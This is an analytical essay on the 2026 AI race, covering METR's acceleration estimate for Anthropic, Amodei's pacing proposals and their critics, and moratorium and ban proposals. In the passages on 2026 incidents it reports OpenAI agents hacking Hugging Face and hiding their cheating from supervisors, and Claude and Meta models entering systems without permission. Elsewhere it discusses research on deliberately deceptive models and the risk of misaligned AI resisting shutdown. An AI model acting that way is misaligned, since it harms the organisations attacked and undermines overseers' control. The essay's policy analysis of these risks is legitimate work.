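The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

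Anthropic also had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing this evidence could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. METR disclosed its conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it complained about the removals.

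METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, even though a company about to sell shares might want to look as if it was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

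### What a faster leader would mean for the gap

Simple arithmetic converts METR's numbers into a lead over a rival that did not speed up. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and then works at s times the rival's pace for a year. It ends the year ahead by 3 + 12 × (s − 1) months of progress at the rival's pace, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's level at that point. Dividing that by s gives the time since the leader passed the rival's level at the end of the year, which is what Raschka measures.

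| Leader's pace, compared with the rival's | Time the rival would need to match the leader | Time since the leader passed the rival's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.4 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1.9 times | 14 months | 7 months |
| 2.9 times | 26 months | 9 months |

If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while Moonshot kept to the old one, Kimi K3.1 Pro should have been roughly seven months behind in December, but it was only three. This may be partly because METR counted unreleased models and Raschka could not. But Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup, made before METR added its newest unreleased models, was already a factor of 1.7. Moonshot probably sped up too, or got better at copying. The two studies also use different indexes, so the comparison is rough.

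If every developer speeds up equally, leads become shorter. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead would shrink to about seven weeks. Evidence that AI research is accelerating therefore does not show that leads will last. The case for winning depends on one developer or country speeding up more than its rivals and continuing to do so.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them, and people remained central to the work. This is impressive progress for seven months, but agents that fail at more than half of these two-to-eight-hour tasks cannot yet run a research programme.

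thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much slower gains on real work than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. Naam's evidence is closer to researchers' daily work, but hardly any of it comes from Anthropic, where the case for acceleration is strongest. Full self-improvement within a year is possible, but the published evidence does not make it likely.

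### What could let a rival catch up

Copying is the most obvious thing that would stop a leader from pulling away. A rival can train on a stronger model's answers, read published research, or steal secrets. This should help more as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that copying let a rival close a tenth of the gap every month. A leader working at 1.9 times the rival's own pace would gain 0.9 months of progress each month. It would stop pulling away once it was nine months ahead, because copying would then close 0.9 months of the gap each month. Any fixed fraction would set some limit, unless the leader kept getting faster.

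Anthropic's reason for removing METR's evidence suggests that it takes copying seriously, since it would not need to hide evidence that rivals could not use. It also strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. The best defence is to keep a model private, because rivals then cannot train on its answers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If developers keep their best models for their own research, copying could become much less effective.

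Staff take knowledge with them when they move, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. Such moves are less common between the United States and China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Some well-known people have gone back to China, including the head of Moonshot, but staff moves are more likely to reduce one American company's lead over another than America's lead over China.

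Limits on computing power can help either the leader or its rivals. If AI can produce research ideas faster than a developer can test them, the supply of chips will hold back the leader and give its rival time to catch up. METR saw no evidence that this would be a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times while investigating and was not confident, and Anthropic removed the details.

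Chinese developers are already short of chips. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it could get less computing power. This shortage is the best argument for expecting the American lead to last, since a rival that knows how to build a better model still cannot train it without enough chips. But the restrictions have also pushed DeepSeek to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Whether the lead lasts may depend on how soon those chips become good enough, which is uncertain.

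### How large a lead would be enough

Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes that in practice the answer is that more is always better. This is a serious weakness in the case for winning, because if no lead is ever large enough, the argument rules out ever slowing down, and measuring the gap cannot change anyone's mind.

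Amodei sets a more definite limit, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because China would otherwise pull ahead. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is already so far behind that Amodei's plan would not endanger America's position. On public estimates, the United States would still be in front after a pause of a month or two, but probably not after a year. But a rival that relies on copying would progress more slowly if it had nothing new to copy, so each month of delay would shorten the lead by less than a month.

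### Whether China is running the same race

The argument also depends on the assumption that China is trying to reach the same finish. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 suggests a race, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting industry, public services and consumers to use AI. The newer plan sets targets for adoption but no date for building AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The Chinese state and Chinese companies may want different things, as the government and companies do in the United States.

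Qian examines several Chinese advantages that worry Americans and finds most of them exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power doesn't help a developer that has no chips to run. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so developers in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, material. Qian thinks that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and that fear of losing makes them look for evidence that they are losing.

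China's reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would serve nobody's interests. The Global Times, a state newspaper, accused the United States of trying to hold back Chinese AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Trump's supporters could take this as proof that China will not slow down, but it is weak proof because Amodei had not offered China an equal bargain. He wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and that democracies should keep their own lead as large as possible while they slowed down. A government would probably object to that whether or not it was racing to AGI. China might respond differently to a proposal that bound both countries equally.

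Belief in a race can also help create one. American officials restrict chip exports to China because they fear that it will overtake the United States. Chinese companies then work harder on their own chips, which American officials can take as a sign that China is racing. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips fits this pattern. But China wanted to make its own advanced chips long before the current restrictions, so fear of a race has probably sped up its efforts rather than started them.

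People who want to win can reasonably reply that even if China is not racing to AGI today, it could start tomorrow. Intentions can change much faster than defences, so a country that waited for proof of a rival's intentions might get it too late to prepare. Finding and fixing 10,000 weaknesses in important software takes months, for example, and the defenders who used Mythos Preview had only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

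The reply is a stronger argument for preparing than for refusing to slow down. A new policy in Beijing would not produce advanced chips overnight, and the United States would probably see signs of a large building programme before that programme produced a better model. Better security and a reserve of computing power would protect against a change in Chinese policy without requiring every developer to work at full speed. Chinese officials can also apply this reasoning to the United States, whose president has given them more reason to do so by saying that whoever wins AI wins.

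## The view that careful developers should lead and set the pace

Like Trump, Dario Amodei wants to stay ahead of China, but he also thinks it matters which companies lead and how they behave. For years he has argued that a careful company among the leaders can make the whole industry safer. Since September 2026 he has also argued that the leading companies should slow down and that governments should make sure they do.

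### The race to the top

Amodei explains his "race to the top" theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so a careful company can reduce the risk from its own. He thinks it can also reduce the risk from other companies' models, because rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes and may have to match its practices to attract the same staff. Its reports on its own risks also help the public oversee the industry.

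Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise its safety practices whatever their real reasons for joining.

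Anthropic decided early on that publishing safety research without building the most powerful models would not be enough, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (July 2023). In one experiment Vox described, researchers were making a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. They could not have learned much from a model too weak to deceive anyone. Amodei's other reason for building powerful models is that a leading company has more influence on its rivals, although he thinks the race to the top still works to some extent from behind.

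Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said his company is pursuing recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The better Anthropic's models get, the more pressure OpenAI is under to do this. Amodei's test is whether the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. Answering that would require weighing the practices that spread because of Anthropic against the time the world lost because of it, and nobody has good figures for either.

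Some people at Anthropic seem to hold a simpler theory that the most careful company should reach AGI first. Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said publicly that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Amodei says this is not what he means by a race to the top. But after the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled better. The difference matters because a company that has to arrive first can hardly ever risk slowing down, while one that leads by example can still do some good from second place.

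### What rivals have copied

The best evidence for the theory is the spread of safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on what safeguards a given capability requires before training or release continues. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading developers followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May.

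But governments were pushing in the same direction. Britain asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta and xAI produced theirs only after that. Anthropic's example probably influenced what the early frameworks looked like, but official pressure better explains the later ones. California now requires large developers to have a framework.

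Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, are a clearer case of copying. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on September 12, 2026. Altman called it "a great idea" the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure the public, since its agents had attacked another company that summer, but Altman openly took the idea from Amodei. Zvi reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

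Rivals have been slower to copy practices that lose customers. In a reply reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei gave two examples to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that they also block legitimate biologists, and competitors use this to sell their own more permissive models. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating from other countries, and Amodei believes it is still the only frontier developer to do so. The examples show that Anthropic makes sacrifices, as he intended, but they also suggest that a careful company sometimes loses business while its rivals don't.

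The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on safety, found similarly uneven results. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral all got failing grades. All these companies could see what Anthropic was doing, so its example was clearly not enough to make all of them careful.

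Developers have also loosened restrictions together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and the index reports that all four gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic kept some limits and is fighting the White House in court over them.

### Why Amodei turned to pacing

By the summer of 2026, people in the industry were asking for a way to slow it down. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They also called for an industry-wide pause, according to Fortune. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than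 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for joining them (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up AI research, and progress might outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test in July. The damage was small, but he feared that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. Other developers, including Anthropic, had had similar but less serious incidents, so he did not treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

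By "pacing" he means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. His plan has three parts:

- Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously the difficulty of checking them.

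He did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, objecting that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study and try to correct. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

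Part of this argument is good. If safety researchers learn more from stronger models, a month of delay is worth more later than earlier, as long as it comes before the models are too dangerous to study. But the bacteria comparison is exaggerated. Anthropic was already studying deception in Claude in 2023, and must have expected to learn something from it. Amodei also wants time now for the public to decide how to use AI, and legislators could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws, however weak the models were.

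If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, halving it would only return the company to roughly its speed in 2024 and 2025, so pacing would not necessarily feel slow.

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed that American law should require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI research to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would set the pace of frontier development by barring developers from training or releasing a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved too. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

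Six weeks is a real concession if, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is far less than the year or two he had hoped to gain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, which mildly supports the claim that developers can afford safe practices.

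### Who agreed, and on what

The leading developers' statements, which The Indian Express collected, were less alike than headlines about the September essay suggested. Those headlines gave the impression that the developers had agreed to slow down.

Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and made a specific promise about evaluators. He thought companies could start without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption, whereas Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government support. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had already supported a slowdown by signing the 2023 letter, but xAI's failing grade makes it hard to know what he planned to do.

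Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He also promoted Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would develop tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors and efforts to make pacing "more than just talk". He also wanted to "accelerate and spread" the benefits of AI, with room for open-source models and no control by a handful of companies. This was partly a warning that Amodei's plan could lead to such control.

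None of the four said what speed he would accept or offered to stop if the others did. They agreed most clearly on outside scrutiny, the easiest part of the plan to accept because it doesn't require a developer to slow down.

### The charge that Anthropic is not a safe company

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of exploiting its reputation for safety while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

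Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People who want opposite things can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, so their signatures are little evidence of what the company should do instead.

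There is good evidence that Anthropic is racing. Its investor filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next and may give the company a competitive advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement and chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic warned of extinction in public while being "pedal to the metal" in private. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond. Some of Anthropic's staff do take the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, has put the risk of extinction from AI above 10 percent within the next decade.

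Amodei had already answered similar charges from Calvin, who listed Anthropic's chip-design team, its enormous deals for computing power and its heavy use of AI in its own research. Amodei said these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. This is a weak answer, because the company could have changed course afterwards. The six-week delay is a better answer, but it came twelve days after the statement.

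In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, a change Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. The dispute over its lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says it pushed for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. Both could be true, since companies often support a bill and try to soften parts of it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded to Calvin that the company could have handled this better, and he wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further.

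A company can race to build artificial general intelligence while warning of its dangers, without contradicting itself, if it believes that others will build it anyway and take less care. But its example may encourage the others. In a 2025 debate, the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but argued that by building AI they made it "okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). The race to the top depends on people admiring Anthropic, and if Shapira is right, that admiration contributes to the harm.

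### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name", objecting that a few dominant companies want to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a promise by the leading developers to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

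The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* sets out how the companies might profit. Rules that Anthropic can easily afford could ruin a start-up and might put an end to open-source models. Developers could also spend less on training without worrying that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. This last point is probably the strongest, since most of Anthropic's revenue has come from models less than six months old. If rivals released new models less often, each Anthropic model would stay competitive for longer.

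Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That record is decent evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic was asking for rules when it was much smaller. But sincere people can still form a cartel, so the wording of any waiver matters more than their motives. Talks about test results and incidents would be fairly easy to defend. An agreement on release dates or computing budgets would be much closer to a cartel, but would also do much more to slow the race.

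The Indian Express reported that David Sacks asked why the companies needed the government when they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Amodei answers that regulation also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily. On his theory, a developer that slowed down alone would also lose some of its influence over those companies.

### Why a leading company should set the speed

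In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that this is not a reason to let him design the rules. He says Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was not worried enough to delay its share sale. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit the company, and that it can revise them whenever they get in its way.

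Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn may soon want a job at the company. If the company pays its evaluators well, they depend on it for that pay. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, the kind of arrangement Karpf was worried about.

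METR's October assessment supports both sides of this argument, since METR openly criticised Anthropic but had to let the company remove evidence before publication.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Even in the September essay, Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in the November one he called for government agencies, or testers they license, to examine models. He also wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". The two now agree that the government should be in charge, but they still differ on how much Anthropic should shape the law, and Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission used the powers it already has.

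Zvi's more basic objection is that even the most careful company may not be careful enough. Amodei assumes that good engineering and some caution can make the risks very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei is so confident, or of how Anthropic would discover that he was wrong. Having careful companies in front makes sense if the problem is as manageable as Amodei thinks, but if it is much harder, Anthropic is leading its rivals more quickly towards a standard that will not protect anyone.

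Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped together, so Zvi has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone.

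## The view that the race should be stopped

After Amodei's September essay, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development".

People who hold this view argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the first company or country to build one would lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. This would be true even of the most careful developer. They think slowing down would only postpone the disaster. Senator Bernie Sanders compares the race to speeding towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

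Slowing down would do a lot of good if researchers used the extra time to work out how to control these systems, as Amodei expects. But nobody can say how long that will take, so people who want to stop the race think it safer to wait for a solution than to guess at a safe speed. Researchers could also keep studying today's models during a moratorium, and Amodei thinks those models are now capable enough to be worth studying.

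### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted both texts in a draft bill the following March.

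The letter would have stopped the next generation of ordinary models for a fixed time. The statement would allow those models but ban something much more powerful until the world met a condition, with nobody appointed to decide when that had happened. Krueger's moratorium would go further than either, covering all frontier development with no end date.

### How racing could make everyone lose

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest recent account of the dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country that races risks being overtaken by its rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

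At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. This is a good reason not to start one, but it gives a single country little reason to stop alone, since a rival could then overtake it more easily.

Racing could lead to war in several ways. Armies would automate faster, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each believe that they would win. A government might fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence, and decide to strike first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any government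 would strike first yet, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. Policymakers would no longer dismiss it if one country's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed.

The risk of losing control comes from how developers train AI. They reward a model for its behaviour but mostly cannot see what causes it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. A model might therefore pursue a different goal once people are using it. More power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and a shutdown would prevent it from achieving most of them. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, even if it had no hostility towards people.

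Racing makes this more likely because AI is quicker to build without worrying about safety. Developers have less time for safety research, keep more secrets, and find it harder to work with colleagues in rival countries. They will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious could decide the outcome for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

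The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control even their current models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the attack on Hugging Face and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Claude models got into three organisations' systems without permission, and that a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test.

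These incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Rendall and colleagues make the more modest claim that even someone who thinks the danger improbable would be foolish to ignore it.

They do not call for a ban either. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, making any limit on capability hard to maintain. They think it may be more feasible to steer development towards AI that helps defenders, and for the United States and China to do safety research together. Their paper therefore supports the moratorium's account of the problem more than its proposed solution.

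### What the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit

Sanders first tried to stop the construction of the data centres that AI depends on. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, to halt new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

In September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before deploying one. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban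 powerful AI in the US*.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. Sanders's office compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress in the midterms, but Trump could still veto the bill. He told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

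The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, and by the San Diego group's reasoning it would have covered models already on sale. By September 23 the sponsors were describing superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity.

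The later wording is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, but like many definitions of AGI, it does not specify whether a system must outperform the median adult or the best specialists. Raus (2026) objects in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal definition can establish when a model has reached superintelligence. A somewhat arbitrary line might be enough, but developers facing 20 years in prison would need to know in advance which side of it they were on.

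### The precursor traits

The bill tries to stop developers well before superintelligence by also banning AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a single one is enough, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for a company's internal use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes some of the other traits. Current models show signs of at least these five:

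| Precursor trait | Signs of it in current models |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic considers the risk serious enough to block some legitimate biologists |
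| Deceiving humans | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating |
| Modifying its own functions | Astra wrote programs to help itself play unfamiliar games, though this may not count |

Reason therefore argues that the bill would criminalise current AI because of what future AI might do. Reason, a libertarian magazine, tends to dislike new regulation, but this reading is hard to avoid. In a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors themselves stated that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI".

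The sponsors could reply that they want to stop frontier development anyway, and that waiting until superintelligence is unmistakable would be too late. They also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden ones. That might work for some knowledge about weapons, but it is hard to see how it could work for AI research, which consists largely of writing and testing software, one of the main things customers pay for models to do.

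Most of these traits are also a matter of degree. A chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive people, but that alone doesn't suggest it could take over the world. A better law would set a threshold for each ability and specify how to test for it, as OpenAI does for hacking.

After METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration, Casar began to promote a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thought it might attract Republican support. It would target the danger that Amodei and others consider most urgent, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the existing bill uses once and does not define. Engineers at every leading developer already use AI to help build its successors, so Congress would have to decide how much human involvement would keep such work legal.

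### The lawsuit to freeze development

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an immediate order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The order would bar each company from developing or deploying AI more capable than its own best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

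The advocacy groups' case relies on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on AI safety and computer security, and they cite the executives' own warnings as evidence. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This claim is presumably meant to show that the companies affected them directly.

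A limit based on current models avoids having to define superintelligence, much as the 2023 letter did by naming GPT-4. But the court would still have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that was better at medicine and worse at programming, and whether unreleased models counted.

The order would limit each company to the level of its own best model, so Meta could not build a model as good as Anthropic's, and Anthropic would keep its advantage without having to train anything new. Companies outside the lawsuit could carry on. Moonshot is only months behind, so a freeze on these five companies might soon leave a Chinese developer in front.

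Some state governments have asked for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want a court to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. These requests would let development continue on certain conditions, so they are closer to Amodei's position than to Krueger's.

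### What a stop would cost

A moratorium could delay new medicines and economic growth. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. His reply addresses the concern for specialised systems, but a general model that is good at designing drugs may also be good at designing toxins, which is one of the forbidden traits.

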